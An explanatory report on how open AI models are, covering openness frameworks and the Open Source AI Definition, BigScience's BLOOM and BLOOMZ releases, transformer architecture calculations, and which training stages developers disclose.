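The Linux Foundation's framework, described in *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024), separates "completeness", which is how many components a developer releases, from "openness", which is whether each component's licence lets anyone use, study, modify and share it. The scores above combine the two. *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (LF AI & Data, 2024) lists 17 components and sorts models into three classes.

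| Class | What a developer must release |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card |
| II, Open Tooling Model | All of Class III, plus code for training, running and evaluating the model, evaluation data, supporting software |
| I, Open Science Model | All of Class II, plus training data, data-processing code, checkpoints, research paper |

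Every required component needs an open licence except the training data, which may come under any licence. Nothing can compensate for a component that is missing or restricted, so a developer that published all its data, code and checkpoints but limited what people may do with the weights would not qualify even for Class III.

A model's openness rating can depend on how researchers treat licence restrictions. BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, has a licence that prohibits certain harmful uses, so White and colleagues call the model "source-available" instead of open. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse give such licences full marks, on the grounds that they discourage harm.

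Developers classify their own models under the framework. No central authority checks them, though anyone can dispute a classification.

### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published the first version of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under this yes-or-no test, an AI system qualifies if anyone may use, study, modify and share it for any purpose without asking permission. To make modification possible, the developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system".

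The developer does not always have to release the data itself. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sets out four cases:

- Data that anyone may copy and reshare: the developer must share it.
- Data that is publicly viewable, such as web pages: the developer must say where to find it.
- Data that others can obtain, perhaps for a fee: the developer must say where to get it.
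- Data that the developer cannot share, such as patient records: the developer must describe it in detail, including how it was collected.

A checklist from the Open Source Initiative maps these requirements to the Linux Foundation's components, and they do not match any single class in the foundation's framework. Data-processing code is required, although only Class I includes it, while the model card and evaluation results are optional, although even Class III, the lowest class, includes them. A model could therefore meet the definition without reaching Class III.

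Volunteers tested the definition on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. BLOOM would probably have passed with a different licence, but a pass-or-fail result does not distinguish it from a model whose developer has withheld most of the pipeline. The Open Source Initiative says these results are not certifications and that it will not review individual systems, so in practice developers can apply the open source label to their own models.

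The table compares the measures by how well a developer could do while keeping its training data unpublished.

| Measure | What it assesses | Result | Best possible result without publishing the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-dimension score | One model | 0–100% | 86% |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | A company and its flagship model | 0–100 | 100, if a third party has access to the data |
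| Artificial Analysis Openness Index | One model | 0–100 | 72 |
| Model Openness Framework | One model | Class III, II or I | Class II |
| Open Source AI Definition | A system or any part of it | Yes or no | Yes, if the developer may not reshare the data and gives enough information about it |

### A verdict or a score

A good argument for a yes-or-no definition is that a licence usually either permits a use or forbids it. A model could average 85% for openness and still have a licence that forbids the one thing a hospital wants to do with it, which the average would not show. A definition also gives funders and lawmakers a rule they can apply without first agreeing how much each criterion should count, and others can add stricter requirements. The report *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) takes roughly this approach, recommending that the EU make the definition a minimum condition for funding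 and use the Linux Foundation's framework to reward greater openness.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse reply that a single label leaves out most of what an assessor has learned, and that a single threshold gives companies one target to lobby against or to meet with as little effort as possible. If the licence decides whether a model counts as open, a developer can release the weights under an open licence and keep everything else private, even though the weights reveal little about how it built the model. They compare this with fair-trade coffee, where large companies adopted the label and then weakened the standard behind it. They made the same case to the Open Source Initiative in a forum thread, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, while the Initiative was still drafting its definition.

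The lobbying objection works best against rules based only on licences. The finished definition also requires training code and data information, so openly licensed weights alone don't pass. A graded score would still need a threshold if it were used in a law that treats open-source models differently, as the EU's AI Act does, and Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accept that regulators could set a cutoff on their scale. Companies could then lobby over how much each feature counts toward the score. The advantage of a graded assessment lies more in its published record of each feature, which shows what a developer left out.

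Le Hors (2026), in the talk *MOT*, describes a compromise that the Linux Foundation's framework already uses, in which each component's licence is either open or not, while completeness is a matter of degree. This seems sensible, since users can't partly have permission but developers can partly disclose a model.

### Must the data itself be public?

The data rule, which does not require open training data, was the most disputed part of the definition. On the day the definition was released, BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024) called this a gap that would eventually need filling.

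The Open Source Initiative argues that a stricter rule would exclude open-source AI from fields such as medicine, where developers may train on records they cannot legally share. Another hospital could use a detailed description of the data to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. Copyright law can also allow developers to train on a text but not redistribute it, and the public domain differs from country to country. Open-source developers restricted to freely shareable data would be left with a tiny niche, while closed competitors could train on anything.

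It also argues that people seldom need the original data to modify a model. Volunteers who analysed existing systems for the definition rated the code for training and data processing as more important for this purpose than the data. The methods in the previous section partly support this view, because someone can apply instruction tuning or DPO to downloaded weights without the pretraining text. In ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* (2024), Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla pointed out that the rule still requires more than many supposedly open-source models provide.

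Critics answer that data is too closely tied to a model's behaviour to leave out. Supporters of the rule had compared undisclosed data to the proprietary system libraries that some open-source programs rely on. A critic in the forum thread *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data* rejected the comparison, arguing that people can run the text editor Emacs on Apple's closed operating system and verify what it does, but can't do the same for a model trained on data they cannot see.

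The critics have a stronger case when the goal is to study a model, because a description contains only what the developer noticed and chose to report. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse give the example of LAION, an open collection of images in which outside auditors found pornography and harmful stereotypes. They allow exceptions, and say that experts should privately examine data that may contain child sexual abuse material before anyone releases it.

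Another forum thread, *Welcome diverse approaches to training data*, proposed a middle position in which a developer could use proprietary data but would have to give others the right and the means to rebuild the system using only open data. The Open Source Initiative says its definition already lets people retrain a system without the data that can't be shared. However, few could afford to retrain a large model.

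The medical example is a good reason to allow exceptions, but it is less convincing for general chatbots, which learn mostly from public web pages. Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 also show that developers can release a chatbot's training data. Under the definition, people should be free to study a system as well as modify it, but data information helps much more with modifying it than with studying it. Even for modification, nobody has settled how much information is enough, and the checklist lists the data requirement as "subject to interpretation" when the developer withholds the dataset.

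### Documentation that nobody has tested

A release can do well on all of these measures even if nobody has tried to rebuild the model. The European index and Artificial Analysis rely on what developers publish, the transparency index also uses companies' own reports, and the Linux Foundation lets developers classify themselves. Wan and colleagues assess whether outsiders could reproduce a company's evaluations, but they award the point when the company discloses the code and prompts, even if nobody has run them.

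*Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026), a study of another research field, lists increasingly strict checks: whether the code and data are available, whether the code runs, whether it runs after minor fixes, and whether it reproduces the reported results. The openness measures mostly check only availability. Under them, OpenAI would get credit for publishing its summarization paper, despite the missing square root that the replication team found.

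Testing every release in full would cost too much, but researchers can test parts of a release, as in the rerun of Olmo 3's post-training stages. An index could record such attempts, including failures, or include a check of whether a developer's filtering code turns a sample of raw web pages into the text the developer released.

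## What did the BLOOM family make public, and was it trained on human feedback?

BLOOM is a large language model that BigScience, an open research collaboration, released in July 2022. BigScience published the model's weights, code and training log. It also documented the training data in detail, although outsiders can directly download fewer than half of the datasets. BigScience also released BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM that follows instructions. BigScience did not train either model on human feedback. Researchers have ranked BLOOMZ among the most open alternatives to ChatGPT, whose training did include human feedback.

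### How BigScience built BLOOM

BigScience, the project that built BLOOM, grew out of a grant of computing time on Jean Zay, a French government supercomputer. Hugging Face and French language-technology researchers started the project, and more than 1,200 people eventually registered, according to its main paper, *BLOOM* (2022). The model has 176 billion weights, about as many as GPT-3. At the time, only a few industrial laboratories had full access to models of this size, and Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) presented BLOOM as a way to change that.

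The participants first assembled a training corpus called ROOTS, which holds 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023) explain in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* that participants chose and documented the sources for 62% of the corpus, often at events they ran with local research communities. The other 38% came from OSCAR, a processed collection of web pages from Common Crawl. Any group of three or more fluent speakers could add a language if they agreed to select its sources and guide the processing. Native speakers set the thresholds for the web filters, which removed about 5% of the Basque documents and 49% of the Bengali ones.

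The number of languages is a poor measure of how well BLOOM handles each one. English makes up 30% of ROOTS, while the Niger-Congo languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, together contribute about 0.4 gigabytes. Chitumbuka, the smallest, has 170 kilobytes, less than many single books.

The team trained BLOOM on 366 billion tokens over about three and a half months, using 384 graphics processors. Olmo 3's main pretraining phase used roughly 15 times as many tokens. ROOTS contains about 341 billion tokens, and the team repeated 25 billion of them because research published during the run suggested that large models needed more data.

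### What BigScience released

BigScience released BLOOM in six sizes, from 560 million to 176 billion parameters, along with the settings for each. It also published its data-processing tools, evaluation code and test prompts. Participants wrote a model card for the finished model and a similar card for each checkpoint.

The public training log records what went wrong during training. On average, one or two processors failed each week, and a software bug and a shortage of disk space each caused stoppages of 5 to 10 hours. The prediction error jumped once, but the model soon recovered. The data documentation also reports errors, such as a bug in the processing code that restricted the program code in ROOTS to files under GPL licences. Someone with only the weights would have had little chance of discovering this.

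The team also estimated that training BLOOM caused about 81 tonnes of carbon emissions: 25 from the electricity for the training itself, 45 from idle equipment and 11 from manufacturing the equipment. Meta's OPT, a model of similar size, used less electricity than BLOOM (324 megawatt-hours against 433), but that electricity caused about 70 tonnes of emissions, against BLOOM's 25, because BLOOM was trained in France, where the largely nuclear grid emits much less carbon. The final training run accounted for only about 37% of the emissions from all the project's computing.

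### How much of ROOTS can outsiders get?

BigScience offers 223 of the 498 datasets in ROOTS for direct download. It held back the other 275 because of their licences, privacy risks or agreements with the organizations that supplied them. To download *roots_en_uncorpus*, a dataset of United Nations documents, users must share their contact details and accept the project's ethical charter.

Of the datasets, 45% are downloadable, but they could contain a much larger or smaller share of the text because the datasets differ so much in size. Researchers who need the rest can apply for access to the full corpus.

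Anyone can search the whole ROOTS corpus. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) describes a search engine that returns extracts from every dataset, including those that BigScience does not distribute. Its fuzzy search limits extracts to 128 words, which is too short for anyone to reconstruct the corpus.

The search tool turned up evidence that BLOOM's training corpus contains material from XNLI, a multilingual benchmark, so researchers should not test the model on it. Piktus and colleagues also used the tool to study memorization. BLOOM could complete Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, which appears in at least 47 sources in the corpus, but not a line from *Macbeth* that appears in at least 7. Two quotations are not enough to establish a pattern, but nobody could make this comparison for ChatGPT because its training corpus is not public.

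Searching the corpus is useful only to people who know what to look for. Anyone who wants to retrain the model would need the full corpus and would have to apply for it. Piktus and colleagues note that this corpus still contains unredacted personal information. The team ran a script to remove such details from the OSCAR pages before training, so an exact repeat would have to apply the same script.

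### From BLOOM to BLOOMZ

BigScience had already made a smaller English model better at following instructions. Participants wrote more than 2,000 prompts for over 170 existing datasets. The prompts turned each dataset's entries into questions with known answers. For example, a film review labelled "positive" could become a question about whether the reviewer liked the film. The team tuned the model, T0, on part of the resulting collection, which was called P3. On tasks it had not trained on, T0 beat models ten times its size that had not been tuned this way.

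In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to BLOOM. They wanted a model that would learn a task in some languages and perform it in others. They extended P3 into xP3, which covers 83 datasets, 46 languages and 16 kinds of task, and also made a version with translated prompts.

| Collection | Language of the data | Language of the prompts |
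|---|---|---|
| P3 | English | English |
| xP3 | 46 languages | English |
| xP3mt | 46 languages | Machine-translated to match the data |

Comparing models tuned on xP3 and xP3mt isolates the effect of translating the prompts. Comparing P3 with xP3 doesn't isolate the effect of adding languages, because xP3 also adds new tasks, such as translation. Muennighoff and colleagues tuned all six sizes of BLOOM to make BLOOMZ, and tuned mT5, an existing multilingual model with a different design, to make mT0. They released the tuned models and the collections.

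The team trained BLOOMZ on 13 billion tokens of these examples, less than 4% of the number used to pretrain BLOOM. Performance levelled off after 1 to 6 billion tokens, and the team kept the checkpoint that did best on separate validation data.

This is instruction tuning, which corresponds to the first of the three steps OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Nobody ranked BLOOMZ's answers, so there was no preference data to train a reward model on, and the team did no reinforcement learning. Many people worked on the prompts, but they were writing examples for the model to imitate rather than judging its answers.

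### Why a survey of RLHF systems included BLOOMZ

Liesenfeld and colleagues intended their 2023 survey to cover systems that combined a large language model with RLHF. BigScience's project, with BLOOMZ and mT0, was nevertheless one of the two at the top of their list. The other was Open Assistant, which had collected a public RLHF dataset from volunteers. In a later talk, Liesenfeld and colleagues called BLOOMZ "a paragon of openness".

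The 2024 version of the survey renamed its RLHF features "RL", which a caption defined as RLHF or any other tuning that helps a model follow instructions. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse counted xP3 as BLOOMZ's "RL data". The European Open Source AI Index has since dropped the term and instead covers the data and weights of the model that people use.

The broader category is useful for someone who wants an open model that follows instructions. It is misleading in a comparison with ChatGPT, because a good mark for BLOOMZ's tuning data means only that BigScience published the data for the tuning it did. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in further stages and kept their data private. BLOOMZ has no preference data or reward model, published or unpublished, to compare with ChatGPT's.

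BLOOMZ is therefore good evidence that a public project can document pretraining and instruction tuning at the scale of GPT-3. It doesn't show that anyone can publish the data behind a system like ChatGPT, because human judgements are expensive to collect and BigScience had none to release. Readers also can't attribute differences in how the two chatbots behave to openness, because BLOOMZ skipped the human-feedback stages, which Liesenfeld and colleagues consider the most likely reason ChatGPT can follow instructions.

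The broad category also affects the 2023 survey's finding that at most half of the projects shared their RLHF data. If that total includes xP3, the number that shared actual feedback data is smaller.

### Okapi and BLOOMChat

Because the weights were public, other groups could add the later stages. Okapi applied RLHF in many languages to the BLOOM model with about 7 billion weights. According to *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026), Okapi's dataset has three parts for each language: 52,000 pairs of instructions and responses for instruction tuning, 42,000 preference comparisons, and 64,000 instructions for reinforcement learning.

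In every language, Okapi has more examples than OpenAI used for the first and last steps of InstructGPT, but far fewer comparisons.

The 2026 work reused Okapi's data to test whether preferences learned in several languages could help in another language with as few as 100 examples. It took 12,000 examples per language for DPO and 16,000 for reward models. Researchers could not have used xP3 this way because it contains no preference comparisons.

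The AI companies SambaNova and Together built BLOOMChat from the full 176-billion-weight BLOOM. According to SambaNova, they tuned it on three public datasets: OIG, Dolly 2.0 and Open Assistant's OASST1. SambaNova released the model and its own code for preparing the data, training the model and running it. Volunteers had created OASST1 for RLHF, but SambaNova describes BLOOMChat as instruction-tuned on conversations.

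People compared BLOOMChat's answers with those of other models, but only to evaluate it. In a study across six languages, they preferred BLOOMChat 45.25% of the time and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, 54.75% of the time, according to Analytics India Magazine's *BLOOM Finally Blossoms into a Multilingual Chatbot*. They preferred BLOOMChat to other open chat models 66% of the time, according to the announcement quoted by beSpacific. These are the developer's own results, and people can prefer a wrong answer, but the results suggest that instruction tuning on public conversations was enough to make BLOOM a reasonably competitive multilingual chatbot for its time.

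| Model | Training after pretraining | Preference data used in training |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | None | None |
| BLOOMZ | Instruction tuning on xP3 | None |
| BLOOMChat | Instruction tuning on OIG, Dolly 2.0 and OASST1 | None described |
| Okapi | Instruction tuning, reward model, reinforcement learning | 42,000 comparisons per language |

### BLOOMZ and Llama 2 compared

To demonstrate their 14 dimensions, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse compared BLOOMZ with Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 and advertised as open source.

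| Dimension | BLOOMZ | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Code for training, tuning and running the model | Only scripts for running it |
| Base-model data | Documented in great detail | Described only as a mix of publicly available sources |
| Base-model weights | Open download | Download after a consent form |
| Instruction-tuning data | xP3, public | Over a million human comparisons, undisclosed |
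| Final weights | Open download | Download after an access request |
| Code documentation | Thorough and maintained | None |
| Architecture | Several papers, with code | Less detail, scattered across websites and a preprint |
| Preprint | Several, detailed on data and tuning | One, vague on both |
| Peer-reviewed paper | Several, including the carbon study | None known |
| Model card | Detailed | Minimal, with nothing on training data |
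| Data sheet | Yes | None |
| Package | None | None |
| API | Through Petals, a public service | Behind a sign-up form |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 for code, Responsible AI Licence for weights | Meta's own licence |

On the survey's scale, BLOOMZ scored 12 out of 14 points and Llama 2 scored 3. Most of the gap exists because Meta chose to publish little besides the weights, and the gap would remain under any sensible weighting of the dimensions.

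The row on instruction-tuning data compares two different kinds of data. Meta's million comparisons are preference data, which people produced by judging answers under the company's guidelines, whereas xP3 consists of example prompts and answers. Meta withheld its comparisons, which would have been valuable to other developers, even though it used openly shared preference datasets from others to evaluate its own work. But the row does not show whether BigScience would have released a million human judgements of its own.

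By August 2025, the API for BLOOMZ had been paused, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *BLOOMZ* page. People who had downloaded the weights could keep using them.

### The Responsible AI Licence

BigScience released its source code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, but chose a Responsible AI Licence for the weights. This type of licence lets people use a model free of charge but prohibits certain uses. BLOOM's version has 13 restrictions, which the team based on the model card and the project's ethical charter. The restrictions also apply to models derived from BLOOM by further tuning or by distillation (training another model on its outputs). SambaNova therefore had to pass them on to users of its BLOOM-based model, BLOOMChat.

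BLOOM's licence requires users to state clearly that a text is machine-generated, while Llama 2's forbids them to claim that a person wrote it. A website that published unlabelled articles from the model would break BLOOM's licence but might comply with Llama 2's if it made no claim about who wrote them.

BigScience described the licence as a balance between open access and responsible use. Its restrictions keep BLOOM from meeting the Open Source AI Definition, however well documented the model is. In a guide for the European Open Source AI Index, Dingemanse acknowledges that no approved open-source licence covers the weights but considers BLOOMZ's claim to be open source "well-founded". The restrictions probably matter little to someone studying BLOOM, but a company building a product on it would need to check all 13.

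### BLOOMZ in the 2026 index

BLOOMZ was still near the top of the European Open Source AI Index on 27 August 2026. The index appears to list models from most to least open, and BLOOMZ was third, behind YuLan-Mini (from China's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence) and Apertus, and just ahead of Olmo 3.

This position may slightly overstate how open BLOOMZ is. Its entry describes the base model's data as "made available" without mentioning that 275 datasets require an application, and the supporting link leads to the instruction-tuning repository, not to ROOTS. The index also treats all post-training data as a single feature. The instruction data, preference data and reinforcement-learning prompts that Ai2 published for Olmo 3 all count towards this feature, which BigScience could satisfy with xP3 alone.

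## What is known about the architectures of open and closed models?

A language model's architecture is the sequence of calculations that turns a text into a prediction of the next token. Developers choose it before training, which sets the weights those calculations use. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) note in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that almost all current large language models use the same basic design, the transformer. Developers of open models publish the details of their versions. The leading developers of closed models used to publish many of these details but have mostly stopped.

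### How a transformer works

BLOOM is a decoder-only transformer, so each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The model first looks up each token in an embedding table, which has a row of 14,336 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The length of a row is the model's width. The token's row then passes through 70 layers. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step, and adds the result of each to the row.

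Attention moves information between tokens. The layer multiplies each token's row by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It then scores token i's query against the key of each token j, up to and including i itself:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here d is the length of a key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the result is the weighted average of the values. With only two tokens, scores of 2 and 0 would give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Each layer of BLOOM does this in 112 parallel "heads", each with keys of 128 numbers, and a fourth matrix combines the results.

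The feed-forward step handles each token's row separately. It expands the row to four times its width, applies a simple non-linear function and shrinks it again. Normalization rescales the rows between steps to keep the numbers in a workable range. After the last layer, the model scores the final row against every row of the embedding table, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

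The attention formula doesn't account for how far apart two tokens are, so the model also needs a position encoding. BLOOM uses one called ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from the attention score in proportion to the distance. The formula in *BLOOM* gives penalties ranging from about 0.95 per token in the first attention head to 0.004 in the last, so some heads mostly use nearby words while others draw on the whole passage.

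### Calculating BLOOM's size

These settings are enough to work out how many weights BLOOM has. The attention step in each layer has four matrices of 14,336 by 14,336. The feed-forward step has two, each four times that size. Together they equal 12 square matrices per layer:

- Layers: 12 × 70 × 14,336² ≈ 172.6 billion
- Embedding table: 250,880 × 14,336 ≈ 3.6 billion

The total is 176.2 billion. BLOOM's model card on Hugging Face gives 176,247,271,424 because it also counts 13.1 million normalization weights and biases (constants that the model adds after a multiplication). The BLOOM paper gives a vocabulary of 250,680 and mentions 200 reserved tokens. The vocabulary figure must exclude the reserved tokens, because the calculation matches the model card only when the two numbers are added together.

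### Why open weights reveal the architecture

A model's weights are stored as large tables of numbers, and a program can't run the model without knowing how to combine them. The shapes of the tables show only part of this. For example, BLOOM's attention matrices would have the same shape with 56 heads of 256 numbers as with 112 heads of 128. The tables also wouldn't show that BLOOM uses ALiBi to represent the positions of tokens, because ALiBi has no learned weights.

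Developers therefore have to supply the settings and, for unusual designs, the code. Moonshot AI's download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, one of the strongest current open-weight models, tells users to load the model with code that comes with the weights. Moonshot AI's announcement of the previous version, *Kimi K3* (2026), says the company wrote an implementation for vLLM, a popular program for running models, because K3's new form of attention made it harder to reuse earlier calculations.

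Architecture is the one component that every usable open-weight release discloses, but the disclosure needs to cover only what it takes to run the model. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fully open model from the chip company AMD that had an extra module during pretraining to predict one token further ahead. The finished model doesn't use this module, so a less open developer could have left it out of the release.

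A model's code and weights also don't show why its developer chose a design. BigScience documented its reasons for adding an extra normalization step after BLOOM's embedding table. Its preliminary 104-billion-weight model was more stable with this step. Smaller experiments showed that the step made models worse at tasks they had not trained on, but the team kept it because it feared an unstable run. It later suspected that the number format in the preliminary runs had caused much of the instability, in which case BLOOM may not have needed the step.

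### What has changed since BLOOM

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a fully open family of six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The family is unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. The table compares the largest of the six with BLOOM and Kimi K3. Kimi K3's layer counts come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card.

| | BLOOM (2022) | K2-Horizon 375B (2026) | Kimi K3 (2026) |
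|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 176 billion | 379 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Weights used per token | 176 billion | 24 billion | 104 billion |
| Layers | 70 | 61 | 93 |
| Attention | 112 heads, each with its own keys and values | 48 query heads sharing 8 sets of keys and values | 69 layers with a fixed-size memory, 24 with compressed full attention |
| Experts used per layer | No experts | 8 of 192, plus 1 shared | 16 of 896 |
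| Context length in tokens | 2,048 | About 512,000 | 1 million |

K2-Horizon uses rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that their attention score reflects the distance between them. BigScience had found ALiBi better than RoPE in tests on models with 1.3 billion weights, but RoPE lets developers change the speed of rotation later. The K2-Horizon team pretrained on passages of 8,192 tokens and slowed the rotation as it moved to longer ones, which took less computation than pretraining on long texts throughout.

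While generating text, a language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache. At two bytes per number, BLOOM's cache takes 2 × 70 × 14,336 × 2 bytes, or about 4 megabytes, per token. K2-Horizon uses grouped attention, in which six query heads share each set of keys and values. Its cache takes 2 × 61 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 0.25 megabytes, per token, a sixteenth of BLOOM's. Sharing accounts for a factor of six, and having fewer heads and layers accounts for the rest. For a text of 512,000 tokens, K2-Horizon's cache would take about 128 gigabytes and BLOOM's about 2 terabytes.

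Multi-head latent attention compresses the keys and values instead of sharing them between attention heads. Instella-MoE uses this method to store 512 numbers per token in each layer, plus a small part for position, instead of the about 4,096 that its 16 heads would otherwise need.

**Mixture-of-experts layers.** These layers replace the single feed-forward step with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. BigScience did not consider this design for BLOOM, because there was a lack of widely used software for training it at scale on graphics processors. In K2-Horizon, 58 of the 61 layers have 193 experts each, and every expert consists of three matrices of 6,144 by 1,792:

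58 × 193 × 3 × 6,144 × 1,792 ≈ 369.7 billion

In K2-Horizon, the experts hold nearly all of the 376.1 billion weights outside the embedding tables. Each token uses only nine experts per layer, so K2-Horizon needs about a seventh of the computation per token that BLOOM does, although it is twice as large.

Mixture-of-experts layers don't save memory, because any expert may be needed for the next token. The Chinese technology journalist 问舟 (2026) calculates in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Both figures far exceed the memory of any home computer.

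With ordinary attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens, and the cache grows with the text. Kimi K3 uses hybrid attention, in which 69 of its 93 layers replace this cache with a fixed-size memory that they update at each token. Only the other 24 layers need more memory as the text gets longer.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the largest version of the model has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them per token. The model merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens. Some layers then search for the most relevant merged entries and use only those, while others merge more tokens into each entry and use all the entries. DeepSeek estimates that, with a context of a million tokens, the model needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs, even though it uses more weights per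 token.

The newest designs don't fit the label "decoder-only" neatly. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) divides its 40 layers into a 20-layer encoder and a 20-layer decoder, and most of the prompt skips the full decoder computation. The model uses 8 billion weights per token to process the prompt and 16 billion to generate the answer.

### What closed developers disclose

Developers of closed models used to disclose more about their architectures. When choosing BLOOM's design, BigScience observed that all the leading models with over 100 billion weights were decoder-only. It knew this because the companies behind closed models such as GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion weights) had published their designs.

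OpenAI described GPT-4 as a transformer in its March 2023 technical report but withheld the model's size and any further details of its architecture, citing competition and safety. Liu and colleagues write that the developers of GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark have released neither the models' weights nor their architectures.

Nobody outside these companies can repeat the BLOOM calculation for such a model, because it needs the width, the number of layers and the number of experts. Any figure for the model's size that doesn't come from the developer is an estimate, probably a rough one. The model's speed and price are a poor guide to its total size because they depend largely on the number of weights used per token. A model that uses about 100 billion weights per token could have 100 billion in total, if it is built like BLOOM, or 2.8 trillion, if it is built like Kimi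 K3. The company's hardware and profit margin also add uncertainty.

### How much does architecture matter?

Comparing finished models reveals little about the effect of architecture, because the models also differ in many other ways. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, 41 times as many as BLOOM. Even at a seventh of the computation per token, its pretraining took more than five times as much computation overall. Moonshot AI says that Kimi K3 turns computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, but this figure combines the effects of changes to the architecture, the training and the data.

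The K2-Horizon team ran a better test of mixture-of-experts layers by training two models of similar total size on the same data, one with experts and one without. The model with experts used 4.7 billion weights per token and the other used 32.2 billion, yet the first matched the second or came within a few points of it on every benchmark. The main benefit was therefore less computation rather than greater ability, though the experts may not fully explain the result because the model that had them also used a new type of attention.

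In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) isolated the effects of smaller changes by training 64 models from scratch, with up to 8 billion weights and 2 trillion training tokens. The main change added "Canon layers", which mix each token's row with those of the three tokens before it. Transformers with these layers averaged 0.8 to 1.5 points higher across 13 benchmarks than those without them. At the largest size, they reached the same accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with about 30% fewer training tokens.

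Choices other than architecture mattered more. Allen-Zhu cites NVIDIA results in which a better set of web pages raised average scores by 3 to 7 points with the same model size and training budget. Allen-Zhu's ordinary transformer, without Canon layers, also beat NVIDIA's by 2.5 points on the same data and budget. Careful tuning probably explains much of that gap, though the two models also differed in other ways. Post-training can have an even larger effect. Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition about fivefold without changing its architecture.

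But benchmark averages can understate how much architecture matters. Some of Allen-Zhu's models used only linear attention, which has a fixed-size memory like the one in most of Kimi K3's layers. They matched or beat ordinary transformers on the 13 benchmarks, but were worse at finding a person's year of birth in a passage of just 500 tokens. Allen-Zhu suggests this may be the real reason hybrid models keep some full attention. This weakness could matter more than a point or two on the average to someone who wants a chatbot to answer questions about a long contract.

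Fully open models make such experiments easier, because researchers can change the architecture and keep everything else the same. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) used Olmo 3's 7-billion-weight design as its baseline and added layers that process tokens in groups of four. The new model nearly matched an Olmo enlarged to the same size, using 85% of the computation. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) instead kept the architecture and training recipe fixed and changed the dataset.

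*ArchSpace* (2026) proposes a standard test for new architectures, based on Olmo 3's public data and tokenizer. Researchers first compare a new design with its baseline at five small training budgets, then train models with 1 billion weights on 160 billion tokens. Training at this scale is affordable, but the scale may be too small to reveal differences between architectures. At a similar scale (1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens), Allen-Zhu found that most differences between well-tuned architectures nearly disappeared, including the benefit of Canon layers, which was clear in longer runs.

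## Which stages of training do developers disclose today?

Developers who release a model's weights have to disclose its architecture, but they can keep most of the training private. Nearly all of them describe the stages of pretraining and how much text they used, but few identify the text. Closed developers disclose less about training, but they do publish documents about how their models should behave and how they tested them. Data from the feedback stage is scarce in every group, and much of what is public contains judgements made by another model instead of a person.

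### Surveys of models that developers call open

Most of the 15 projects in the 2023 survey by Liesenfeld and colleagues shared source code and some information about their pretraining data, but at most half shared feedback data. Many could not document pretraining because they had tuned another developer's base model, and that developer had not disclosed what it was trained on. None of the 15 had a peer-reviewed paper.

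A year later, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse surveyed 40 text generators whose developers called them open. For roughly the bottom third, developers shared the weights and little else. Models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral ranked low, while Ai2's OLMo, BLOOMZ and AmberChat came close to full openness. Most developers in the bottom half described their data only in generic terms. Almost half of the 40 would have counted as open if judged only on weights, but only a handful would have if judged on instruction-tuning data.

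These two surveys are weak evidence that developers became more secretive. The first covered mostly small projects, and by the time of the second, large companies had begun releasing weights and calling their models open source. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse say that Meta and Mistral lowered the average simply because their weights were so widespread.

The successor to these surveys, the European Open Source AI Index, had about 120 entries on 27 August 2026, including a few speech models. Readers can count its scores by stage, but such a count needs some care because the index's assessors accept any one of the four kinds of data disclosure that Blankvoort distinguishes: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method or the full dataset. A developer that explains only its filters can therefore get the same mark as one that publishes its full dataset.

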